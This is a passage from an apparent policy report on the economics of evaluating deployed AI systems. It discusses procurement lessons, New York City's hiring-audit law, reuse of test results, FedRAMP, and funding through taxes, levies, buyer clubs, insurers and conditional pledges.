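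Each government purchasing team has its own budget and deadlines, and writing up a failure takes time that benefits someone else's project. Agencies therefore have the same incentive as separate hospitals to leave that work undone, even though the same taxpayers fund them all and gain whenever one agency learns from another. Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that lessons from other federal buyers would have helped. They were not free riding, because nobody had shared any lessons for them to use.

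Lack of skill was a problem too. The auditors also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, and officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. A team buying software to help decide veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for comparing bids.

Sometimes the contract limited testing. Emergency managers who needed software to help write disaster plans used an existing contract to meet their deadlines, then found that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the product after the award. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a free chatbot that the agency had not requested. Like a risk score included in a hospital's records system, a free addition bypasses the stage at which a buyer would normally define what the product must do and test whether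 it does.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to the shared repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Such a rule should help when results exist but go unrecorded, as happened with SoKat, but it won't produce tests where no one has the skill to run them.

Ho and colleagues found little sign that agencies plan to do more testing. A 2019 law requires agencies to publish yearly plans for evaluating their programs. In 2024, Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers, but its 2025 evaluation plan does not mention AI. Neither do the latest plans of seven other agencies, including the Departments of Justice and Labor. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer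 than five full-time evaluation staff, and was refused money for a central team. Agencies may still test their AI outside these plans, as Veterans Affairs did with SoKat, but others can find much less about such tests.

### Employers under New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make evaluation mandatory for one kind of AI. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but the law does not require anyone to check whether the software picks good employees.

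*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of 391 employers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, found posted audits at 18 of them and notices to candidates at 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply because a person makes the final choice. Employers judge this for themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell why it is missing.

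In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

Employers' incentives explain the small number of audits better than lack of skill or cost does. An employer without the skill can hire an auditor, and cost cannot be the main reason, at least for popular products, because the city's rules let employers rely under some conditions on one audit that pools several employers' data. A bias audit mainly benefits applicants, and an employer that publishes a bad result gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim. The fines start at $500 and build up, because each day of use counts as a separate violation, but only employers that the city catches have to pay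 them. An employer may therefore reasonably judge that the audit isn't worth doing, as a hospital does with its own checks when patients bear most of the harm from a bad tool.

### Law firms and other companies

Private companies publish much less about their testing than hospitals do, so the evidence on them is thin. Ho and colleagues describe a leading American law firm whose lawyers spent more than a year trying out a custom-built AI assistant. According to press reports in 2024, the firm did not rigorously measure the tool's effect on productivity or profit.

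A law firm has some excuse for relying on informal impressions of an AI assistant. Lawyers are supposed to read whatever the assistant drafts before relying on it, so every use is checked. The benefit may also be better work, which is hard to measure. But informal impressions can mislead. Colorado's labour department, working with Stanford researchers and the US Department of Labor, tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked it, and the results looked better than past records. But when the researchers compared users with a control group, they found no time savings, which was the benefit they had set out to test. A firm that only asked its staff whether they liked the tool, or compared this year with last year, would have judged it a success.

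Many companies seem not to keep checking AI systems after installing them. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Gradient Flow in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI they had in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small firms, 9% did.

That may be the right choice for many small firms. If a shop uses a chatbot to draft emails and the owner reads each one before sending it, formal monitoring would probably cost more than it saved. Going without it is a worse choice for a firm of the same size that lets a chatbot answer customers directly, because the firm may never hear about the wrong answers. The 9% figure doesn't separate these two kinds of firm.

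## How far can one evaluation serve many deployers?

Hospitals that count their health system's test as their own and employers that rely on a pooled bias audit are already using shared evaluations. Sharing works best when many organisations use the same system in the same way. A result becomes less reliable the more a deployer's users, settings or software version differ from those in the test, and deployers often can't tell how much they differ.

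### Why a result may not carry over

The most familiar obstacle is that deployers have different data and users. Bielick and colleagues attribute most failures of predictive accuracy in health care AI to a mismatch between the people in the test and the people the system serves. They cite a review of 62 published models for COVID-19 that found none fit for clinical use, largely because of this mismatch and because nobody had tested the models on new patients as they arrived. A common reporting format can show a deployer that the test left out people like its own, but only a local test can measure how much that matters. If a hospital has too few cases for a local test, Bielick and colleagues suggest that it pool data with similar institutions or use the system only for common conditions on which others have tested it well.

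Configuration can matter as much as the users. LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, has two reported scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the software that ran the test. AI agents also depend on a scaffold, which gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On one hard benchmark, switching scaffolds raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Opus model and lowered that of another. So a deployer can't assume that a published score for a model applies to a product built on it. A common format helps the deployer check whether the configurations match, and if they don't, a short test of its own configuration will usually reveal a large difference.

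Model updates require retesting, which one organisation can do for everybody because the update reaches all deployers. But accuracy can also change without an update. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records, and found a gradual decline that was most noticeable at about one year. Another study simulated 130,000 admissions to intensive care and found that the models became less accurate because they influenced care. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the harm, for instance, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. Each site has to monitor for these changes itself.

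Public evaluation results very often omit prompts and settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 public results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers had recorded none.

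A common format is the obvious remedy, and Batzner and colleagues have built one. It records who ran a test, which model they tested, what settings they used and what the score means. Software converts existing results into the format, and volunteers add them to a public collection, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. *Evaluation Cards* draws on the same collection and shows what each result leaves out, with a plain-language version for non-specialists.

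The format helps find errors as well as gaps. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public set of evaluations from Stanford University, and compared the scores with the official ones answer by answer. They couldn't compare scores on one test because the same recipe had selected different examples. On another, the official records for one family of models contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers.

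But a format can't restore a setting that nobody wrote down. In the collection, 98% of the records didn't name the service or software that ran the model, and the only way to fill such a gap is to rerun the test. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning everything would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the most expensive kinds of test. The collection also depends on which systems people choose to evaluate. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems evaluated most often, so a clinic that buys from a small vendor may find no results to reuse.

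Confidentiality is the hardest limit to remove by technical means. A hospital that can't publish patient records can still publish totals in a common format, and an evaluator can sometimes run a model on private data without releasing the data. Neither method helps a buyer whose contract forbids testing the product or publishing the results. If the contract allows testing but not publication, only the buyer learns the result.

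| Limit on reuse | Common format | Short local test | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different data or users | Shows the mismatch | Measures it, given enough cases | Needed when users change |
| Different configuration | Shows the mismatch | Catches large differences | Needed when settings change |
| Model update | Shows which version the result covers | Catches large changes | Solves it, once for all deployers |
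| Missing prompts and settings | Solves it for future tests if evaluators fill it in | Gives the deployer a result of its own | The only remedy for old results |
| Confidentiality | Helps where totals are enough | Informs one deployer only | Doesn't help |

### General results once, local results at each site

These limits suggest dividing the work between a central evaluator and the deployers. The central evaluator would test what depends mainly on the system, such as its security, its rare failures, and its accuracy for each type of user and task. It would publish the results with all the settings it used and repeat the test after each major update. Each deployer would then test what depends on its own users, configuration and staff.

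Suppose fifty clinics want software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The central evaluator compares 5,000 drafts with recordings, half from ordinary consultations and half from consultations through an interpreter. It finds serious errors in 2% of the ordinary drafts and 8% of the interpreted ones. A clinic that uses an interpreter for one consultation in twenty can expect serious errors in 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 2.3% of its drafts. A clinic that uses one for half of its consultations can expect them in 5%. If the evaluator had published only the overall rate of 5%, the first clinic would have expected more than twice as many drafts with serious errors as it should.

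The second clinic then checks 150 of its own drafts, which should contain seven or eight serious errors if the central result holds there. If it finds fifteen or more, the result probably doesn't hold, since luck alone would produce that many only about 1% of the time. If the clinic's true rate of serious errors is 12%, perhaps because its microphones are poor, it will find fifteen or more about four times in five.

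At ten minutes per draft, the check takes 25 hours. Working alone, the clinic would need about 1,800 drafts and 300 hours to measure the error rate to within one percentage point. If all fifty clinics were like this one, separate tests would take about 91,000 drafts, compared with 12,500 for the central test and fifty local checks. The central test would also be better at finding rare failures. If the software makes a dangerous error in one draft in a thousand, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

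The arrangement still misses some problems. A children's clinic may not resemble either group in the central test, and 150 drafts may be too few to show how badly the software does there. Both tests would miss a rare fault in one clinic's own setup, such as a link that occasionally files a note under the wrong patient. Neither test shows whether doctors correct the drafts before signing them, which determines how many errors reach the patient's record. So after adoption, each clinic also has to track mistakes and how its staff use the drafts.

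### Cloud security: "do once, use many times"

The US government has divided the work on cloud security in this way since 2011, when it set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. An assessor checks a cloud service against common security requirements. Each agency that wants the service can then rely on the same evidence, but still decides for itself whether to authorise it.

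Agencies do reuse the evidence. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new authorisations by reuse and 131 under its established route for new services, or about 2.7 reuses for each authorisation by that route. Some services are reused far more than others. In May 2026, FedRAMP's online marketplace listed 97 authorisations for ServiceNow's government service and 83 for Amazon's government cloud, but one each for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government. The AI services were newcomers, so their counts may grow, but outsiders will find this hard to track because FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse figures in July 2026.

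The program has also had a free-rider problem. Under the established route, a new service needed an agency to sponsor it. A trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, complained in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other departments for both sponsorship and monitoring. By late 2024, a new service that had a sponsor could expect the process to take two to three years. FedRAMP has since built a route called 20x, which relies more on automated checks and doesn't need a sponsor. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was open to all providers and promised "more reusable evidence". The program took about 13 years to approve its first 350 or so services, and MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported the 500th in 2026.

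Agencies seem less careful about the part of the work they can't share. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. They didn't always review the monitoring reports that providers sent. Eight systems are too few to represent the government, but the finding is a warning for any scheme that leaves local checks to deployers. A preview version of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) rules said agencies should share their reasons for accepting a risk, which would give other agencies more to reuse than a list of authorisations.

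FedRAMP also has to handle services that change after their assessment. Under the old rules, providers had to request approval for significant changes, and a few overworked security teams held up new features for the whole government. FedRAMP is now replacing these requests with notices, so providers can make changes and simply inform agencies. This keeps services up to date, but agencies may be using a version the assessor never examined. AI developers that update their models every few months would create the same choice between using an old version and relying on old test results.

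An agency that relies on a FedRAMP authorisation for a chatbot learns how well the service protects data, but not how often the chatbot answers correctly.

### Two new federal programs for AI

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, agreed to work on AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreement supports USAi, a platform where, according to Hansen, agencies can test and use tools such as chatbots and document summarisers. GSA said the centre would help it choose benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, and that the two bodies would write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

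Shared methods save each agency from inventing its own, which is useful where data scientists are scarce. But GSA did not promise to publish the test results. If it keeps them private, agencies will save less work than they could, since twenty teams might follow the same checklist to test the same chatbot.

NIST's other program shares results. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published a road map for testing AI models on data that the developers have never seen. Anyone can submit a suitable dataset with a task, and NIST measures how leading models perform. Developers can submit models, and NIST plans to publish each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty. Data owners don't have to release their data, and developers can't train on the test.

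The program is still very small. It began with one model's results and three tests, which cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports NIST's warning that early scores don't predict performance in all real uses and aren't a government endorsement. A hospital would still need a local test to learn how well a model reads the hospital's scans, unless it had contributed those scans to the program.

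### What can go wrong when everyone relies on one test

If fifty clinics rely on one central test instead of each running their own, a mistake in it affects all fifty rather than one, and no clinic has its own result that would expose the mistake. A shared evaluation can also displace independent ones, because it makes each further test worth less to the clinic that would pay for it. As in the cascade models, an early public result only slightly more accurate than private trials can stop deployers from acting on those trials.

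Independent second results are already scarce. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps must come from different settings or from chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Even so, a buyer who sees only one score usually can't tell whether a second evaluator would have agreed.

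Developers can also tailor their systems to a widely used test. In *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare this with Volkswagen's diesel software, which recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. Scores can lose their meaning even without cheating, because benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Gasser and colleagues recommend that every major evaluation carry an expiry date, after which its owner must show that it still measures what it is meant to.

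Developers can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that Dave and colleagues cite as evidence of leaderboard manipulation, examined Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some developers withdraw scores they didn't like.

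Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

The site's operators disputed the study and argued that it isn't unfair for one developer to submit more versions than another. Earlier that spring they had promised to tighten their rules, after it emerged that Meta's high-ranking entry was tuned for conversation and wasn't the version released to the public. Requiring every submitted version's score to be published would remove the advantage of picking the best one, and a buyer who saw all 27 scores could correct for the selection.

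### A simulation of withheld test questions

Keeping test questions secret is the usual defence against developers who train for the test. In October 2026, Dave and colleagues simulated what effect this secrecy might have. Six imaginary developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, alongside investors, journalists, a regulator and an evaluator. Language models decide for the developers, investors and regulator, while fixed rules govern the customers. The researchers also ran a version in which fixed rules made every decision.

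Each developer's AI has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Each of the 13 benchmarks and each group of customers weights these abilities differently. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. They then compared a case where all the benchmarks were public with one where all the questions were secret.

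Secrecy narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models. In the simulation, the secret questions weigh abilities slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning, and a public medical benchmark weighs knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. The model scores 67. If the secret questions weigh the two equally, it scores 70, although it is no more useful to a doctor. When the researchers gave the secret questions the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

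The researchers chose the weights and defined customer satisfaction by a formula. The results also depend on which benchmarks exist at the start. When the starting set included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. Most importantly for deployers, almost all of the effect in those runs came from scoring the same models differently rather than from developers changing what they built. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on whether secrecy would stop real developers from training for a test, but it does give a good reason to check that secret questions measure the same thing as the test's public description.

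The simulated customers also never test a product themselves. Dave and colleagues note that their results may not apply when business buyers run their own trials, as the fifty clinics would under the division of labour.

### One large evaluation or several smaller ones?

A larger test reduces errors due to chance but not errors in its design, such as a poor definition of a serious mistake. Suppose the clinics would accept note-taking software that makes serious mistakes in up to 5% of drafts, and the true rate is 6.5%. Suppose also that any test has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it pass the software, however many drafts it checks. The clinics can afford to check 5,000 drafts, and they follow the majority result if they run several tests.

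| How the clinics divide 5,000 drafts | Chance of a wrong verdict if flaws are independent | Chance if half of the risk of a flaw is common to all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 5,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Three tests of about 1,700 | 3% | 6% |
| Five tests of 1,000 | 2% | 5% |

Going from one test to three gives most of the benefit. Each smaller test is slightly more likely to give a wrong result by chance, but this matters much less than being able to outvote a flawed test. When the tests disagree, the clinics also learn that something is wrong with at least one of them. The table leaves out the cost of setting up each test, which favours running fewer.

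The last column shows why the evaluators' methods have to be independent. Three evaluators that use the same recordings and the same definition of an error can all make the same mistake. Gasser and colleagues recommend using evaluators with different incentives, so that a pressure that distorts one is less likely to distort the rest. For the note-taking software, three evaluators could each collect their own recordings and decide what counts as a serious error, then publish in the same format. A clinic could then see where they disagree and look for similar cases among its own 150 drafts.

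## How could buyers, insurers and governments share the cost?

Three independent tests of the same note-taking software cost more than one, and the clinics that would benefit have no obvious way to split the expense. Someone has to collect the money, and they usually also decide what to test and who may read the results. Governments, insurers and groups of buyers have long organized shared testing of medical treatments, cars and hospital equipment, and some have begun to do the same for AI.

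### Taxes

If a government tests AI systems with tax money and publishes the results, no deployer can lower its share of the cost by waiting for others to pay. But deployers abroad can read the results for free, which gives each government a reason to leave the testing to another.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before developers release them. The science and technology department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals two years of the planned budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

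The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives its 2026 budget as $11 million and the request for 2027 as $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre until 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by November, and the stopgap funding runs out on December 11 (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails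 and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

Before the new money, the British institute cost each resident a little under 90 pence a year. The American centre costs each resident about three cents.

Ministers and legislators set the priorities of these bodies, and they mostly want to know about threats to national security. According to Gates and Szakal, the American centre plans to cover cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. None of this would help a hospital choose a sepsis alarm. The tools that the institutes build are more useful to deployers. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which any organisation with technical staff can use on its own systems.

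A US Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would bring the American centre somewhat closer to deployers. The centre would help federal agencies run their own evaluations and, at least once a quarter, consult a consortium that includes deployers. But companies would take part voluntarily, and the centre could publish information they marked as confidential only in an aggregated form that doesn't identify anyone. A hospital might learn that two out of five note-taking products had failed a security test without learning which two.

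A government can also pay others to do the work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare government institutes with contractors, grant-funded researchers and the AI companies themselves. They credit the institutes with independence and access to classified information, but consider them expensive. Grants let several teams repeat one another's work and try unusual methods, though the public body has less control over quality. Classified information matters for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon but hardly matters for testing note-taking software, so grants look like the better way to pay for most of the evaluations deployers need. A government could fund the three independent tests of such software this way, if the testers agree to publish their results.

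A testing budget that stays flat in cash terms, like the British government's plan before October, will probably buy less testing each year. Esposito and Zhang argue that a benchmark stays informative only while some of its questions are about as hard as the best models can manage, and that few experts can write such questions. In their model, the cost of replacing worn-out questions rises at an increasing rate as models improve. They recommend public money for benchmarks whose procedures are open but whose current questions stay secret. Their argument about cost applies less to a sepsis alarm, because testing one requires patients rather than expert-written questions.

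### A fee for each person covered

A levy collects money from those who benefit instead of from taxpayers in general. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, created by the 2010 US health reform law, receives money this way. It funds studies that compare treatments to find out which work best for which patients. Health insurers, and employers that insure their own staff, pay the levy, a fixed sum each year for every person they cover.

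For plan years that end between October 2025 and September 2026, the sum is $3.84. A plan may count its members on one day in each quarter and take the average. If an employer counts 10,000, 10,400, 9,800 and 10,200 people, the average is 10,100, so it owes

10,100 × $3.84 = $38,784

The rate began at $1, doubled after the first year, and now rises with national health spending per person. Congress adds money from general taxation, and the institute receives several hundred million dollars a year in total. Few people have heard of the fee, although for each person covered it is more than a hundred times what the average American pays for the AI centre.

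The tax authorities collect the fee, so no insurer can wait for others to pay. Federal programs such as Medicare are exempt, although the contribution from general taxation partly makes up for that. Drug companies and foreign health systems also use the findings without paying. The law requires the institute to publish its findings within 90 days, so the fee pays for a public good.

A board chooses the research. The head of the GAO appoints most of its members, who include patients, doctors, insurers and manufacturers. This keeps ministers further from the choice of studies than they would be at a government institute, though it gives manufacturers a voice. The income is steadier than an annual appropriation, but Congress still controls it. The fee lapsed in autumn 2019, and Congress renewed it that December for ten years.

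A similar levy for AI could be small. If each of the 731 hospitals that used Epic's new sepsis model paid $200 a year, they would raise $146,200. At the earlier rough figure of $25,000 for a silent trial, the money would pay for nearly six trials a year, at hospitals chosen because their patients differ. It could also help fund studies that use a comparison group to show whether patients do better, which single hospitals are least likely to run.

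Counting the users would be harder than collecting the money. Health plans already count their members to charge them, but hospitals use AI for many kinds of task, and some don't know who developed their models. An equal fee for every tool would also make buyers of scheduling software help pay for testing sepsis alarms. A risk-based fee would be fairer, but somebody would first have to judge each tool's risk, which itself takes some evaluation.

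### Clubs

Buyers can also pay for tests together and keep the results to themselves. ECRI, a non-profit in Pennsylvania, has tested medical equipment for hospitals for more than half a century. Hospitals that pay for membership get its detailed findings. Its rules have long barred it from taking gifts or commissions from device makers. Its revenue is in the tens of millions of dollars a year.

ECRI gives everyone a short version of its yearly list of health technology hazards, but only members get the full version, which has detailed steps for reducing each risk (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). ECRI's staff choose the hazards using accident investigations, databases of reported problems and their own tests of devices, so members influence the list mainly through the problems they run into.

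In August 2026 ECRI began accepting reports of errors by AI tools through its network for reporting faulty equipment. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, the network has run since 1972, and reports are free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report and tells the submitter what it found. In ECRI's survey of 124 people in charge of quality, safety or compliance, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who had seen errors may have been more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that hospitals have a good deal of evidence about AI errors and have had nowhere to send it.

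The network deals well with one kind of free riding. A hospital that reports a fault gets an expert's view of what went wrong, so it has a reason to contribute even if it has no interest in helping other hospitals. But reports come in only after someone has encountered the fault, so they can only supplement testing, and they miss failures that nobody notices.

Charging for access to a test result wastes part of its value. In the example of fifty hospitals and a perfect test that costs $130,000, suppose that twenty hospitals cover the cost by each paying $6,500 to join a club that runs the test, and the other thirty have no money set aside for this. Those thirty adopt without seeing the result, which would have been worth an average of $120,000 to each of them, or $3.6 million in all. Sharing the result with them would have cost the club nothing, but if they could read it for free, the twenty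 members would have little reason to pay next time.

The club could charge small hospitals less, or release each result to the public after a delay. The British rules on oil wells similarly kept a company's data confidential for a few years. A delay suits a well better than an AI system, because the rock stays the same, while a developer may have replaced the tested version of a system by the time outsiders can read about it.

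Outsiders can also watch what members buy. If they know that the club tests AI systems before its members adopt them, a member's adoption is much better evidence about a system than an ordinary hospital's, so copying it is sensible. The club then helps the hospitals it excludes, which gives them another reason not to join.

Banks have formed clubs to check their suppliers. Regulators expect a bank to examine the security of any company that handles its data, so a large supplier may receive almost the same questionnaire from hundreds of banks. In 2017 American Express, Bank of America, BNY Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo founded TruSight, which assessed a supplier once and sold the report to any bank that needed it. TruSight was a private company, and its budget isn't public. The founders largely decided what the assessment covered. Olson's point about large users also applies here,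 since five large companies paid for a service that smaller banks could then buy. S&P Global, a financial data company, bought TruSight in 2023.

Two features of this case may not carry over to AI. Banks don't compete on whether a shared supplier keeps its servers secure, so they lose nothing by sharing what they find. But a consultancy that knows which AI system drafts the best proposals would rather not tell its competitors. American regulators also hold each bank responsible for its own suppliers, whatever reports it buys. Most deployers of AI have no regulator who asks to see such a report, so they have less reason to pay for one.

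### Insurers

An insurer covers the losses of many customers. If one insurer fully covers two of the fifty hospitals against the loss from a bad tool, and both adopt the tool without testing it, the insurer expects to pay 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000 for each hospital, or $240,000 in total. It would therefore buy the $130,000 test, which neither hospital would buy alone, and refuse to cover the tool if it failed the test.

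Fully insured hospitals have no reason to test AI tools, because a bad tool no longer costs them anything. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance moves the incentive to evaluate from the hospital to the insurer, and if the insurer doesn't act on it, there is less testing than before.

Insurers can free ride on one another too. Once a result is public, every insurer can stop covering the bad tool, and competition brings premiums down for everyone, but the insurer that paid for the test bears its whole cost. American car insurers dealt with this by paying jointly. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and car insurers still fund it, with a budget in the tens of millions of dollars a year. The institute buys most of the cars it crashes from ordinary dealers and publishes the ratings for anyone to read, so insurers that don't contribute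 still benefit, as do car buyers.

The institute estimates that drivers of cars rated good in its first frontal crash test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who buy those cars.

Carmakers also design for the test. After the institute began crash-testing the front corner on the driver's side in 2012, manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating there too. The institute then added a passenger-side test. An evaluator with a permanent budget can keep revising its tests like this, unlike researchers who publish a single study of a sepsis alarm.

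Insurers choose tests that bear on claims. For cars, these tests cover most of what buyers worry about, because injuries usually lead to claims. But a missed case of sepsis may not lead to a claim if nobody can show that the alarm was at fault, and software that wastes nurses' time never leads to one. Insurers would have little reason to test for either problem.

An insurer may also test alone and keep the result private. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. Its specialists examine a model before they set a price, but outsiders learn at most that the product is insured.

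Some people hope that insurance will speed up AI adoption. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of 300 firms, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a public backstop. A small language model made the firms' decisions about which AI to buy and whether to insure it. To make the losses realistic, the researchers ran an AI agent 68,058 times on office tasks such as deleting old files and drafting emails, and converted its mistakes into amounts of money.

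The 300-day simulation ran three times with insurance and three times without. On average, 84.4% of firms ended up using AI with insurance, and 75.0% without it. Total bankruptcies over the three runs fell from 13 without insurance to 4 with it. With so few bankruptcies, the difference could easily be larger or smaller in another three runs, and a language model's simulation of a firm is at best a rough guide to how real firms behave.

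In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, neither the firms nor the insurers ran tests before a purchase. Firms chose vendors based on price, reputation, expected performance and what other firms did. The simulation also held constant moral hazard, so being insured could not make firms careless, and adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. The result is therefore about how insurance affects adoption, and does not support the idea that insurers will check what their customers adopt.

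Insurance also reduced the panic that spread between firms after bad incidents, and firms stayed longer with their vendors. Yuan and colleagues count both effects as benefits, which they are for a firm that has merely been unlucky. But bad news also breaks cascades, so if a tool really is bad, firms that react less to its failures will keep it for longer.

### Conditional pledges

The fifty hospitals could instead use what economists call an assurance contract, in which each promises money on condition that enough of the others do the same. Each hospital pledges $2,600 towards the $130,000 test. If all fifty sign, the evaluator collects the money, runs the test and gives everyone the result. If any hospital refuses, nobody pays. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, as does Experiment, a similar site for small scientific projects.

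The condition removes the fear of paying for a test that never happens. It also removes free riding, because a hospital that refuses to sign stops the test for itself as well. But a hospital that expects others to refuse has no reason to sign, since its signature would change nothing. If all the hospitals think this way, the contract fails.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which the evaluator promises a bonus to everyone who signs, payable only if the target is missed. Suppose the evaluator asks each hospital for $4,000 and offers a bonus of $2,000. The table gives one hospital's expected payoff in thousands of dollars, valuing an informed decision at 180 and adopting blind at 60, as before.

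| | All 49 others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital signs | 176 | 62 |
| This hospital refuses | 60 | 60 |

Signing is better whatever the others do, so economists call it a dominant choice. All fifty therefore sign, and the evaluator collects $200,000, spends $130,000 on the test and keeps the rest as profit without ever paying the bonus.

In practice, a hospital may forget to sign, or its lawyer may object. If each of the fifty hospitals independently has a 98% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is only 36%. The evaluator would then lose about $36,000 on average, because it would pay bonuses more often than it collected payment.

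It could lower the target to 45 signatures, which fifty such hospitals would almost certainly reach. But then free riding returns. A hospital that expects each of the others to sign with a probability of 98% has about a 1 in 400 chance of providing the deciding signature. That chance is worth about $290 to the hospital, but signing costs $4,000, so it will leave the contract to the others. If many hospitals do the same, the group can no longer count on reaching the target. Tabarrok's contract works best for a small group in which every member can be relied on to answer, such as ten hospital systems whose directors know one another.

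In laboratory experiments, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that refund bonuses make fundraising more successful. The participants were individuals with small sums, so the finding is weak evidence of how finance committees would behave. Nobody appears to have paid for an evaluation of an AI system with a conditional pledge, with or without the bonus. One obstacle may be that somebody has to risk the bonus money, and few evaluators have it to spare. Whoever drafts the contract also decides what the test will cover, and hospitals that want different things tested may never agree on one contract.

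### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who can still free ride | Independence from developers | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Deployers in other countries | High, though governments choose the subjects | Everyone, except where companies' confidentiality prevents it |
| Levy per user | Exempt programs and foreign users | High, unless developers gain too much say on the board | Everyone |
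| Club | Outsiders who copy what members buy | High while the club refuses developers' money | Members, with summaries or late release for the rest |
| Insurers acting together | Insurers that don't join, and all buyers | High, because insurers pay for failures | Everyone |
| One insurer acting alone | Few, since it keeps the result | High if its own money is at risk | The insurer, and customers through the price |
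| Conditional pledges | None if everyone must sign, many if not | High if the buyers choose the evaluator | Those who sign, or everyone if they agree to publish |

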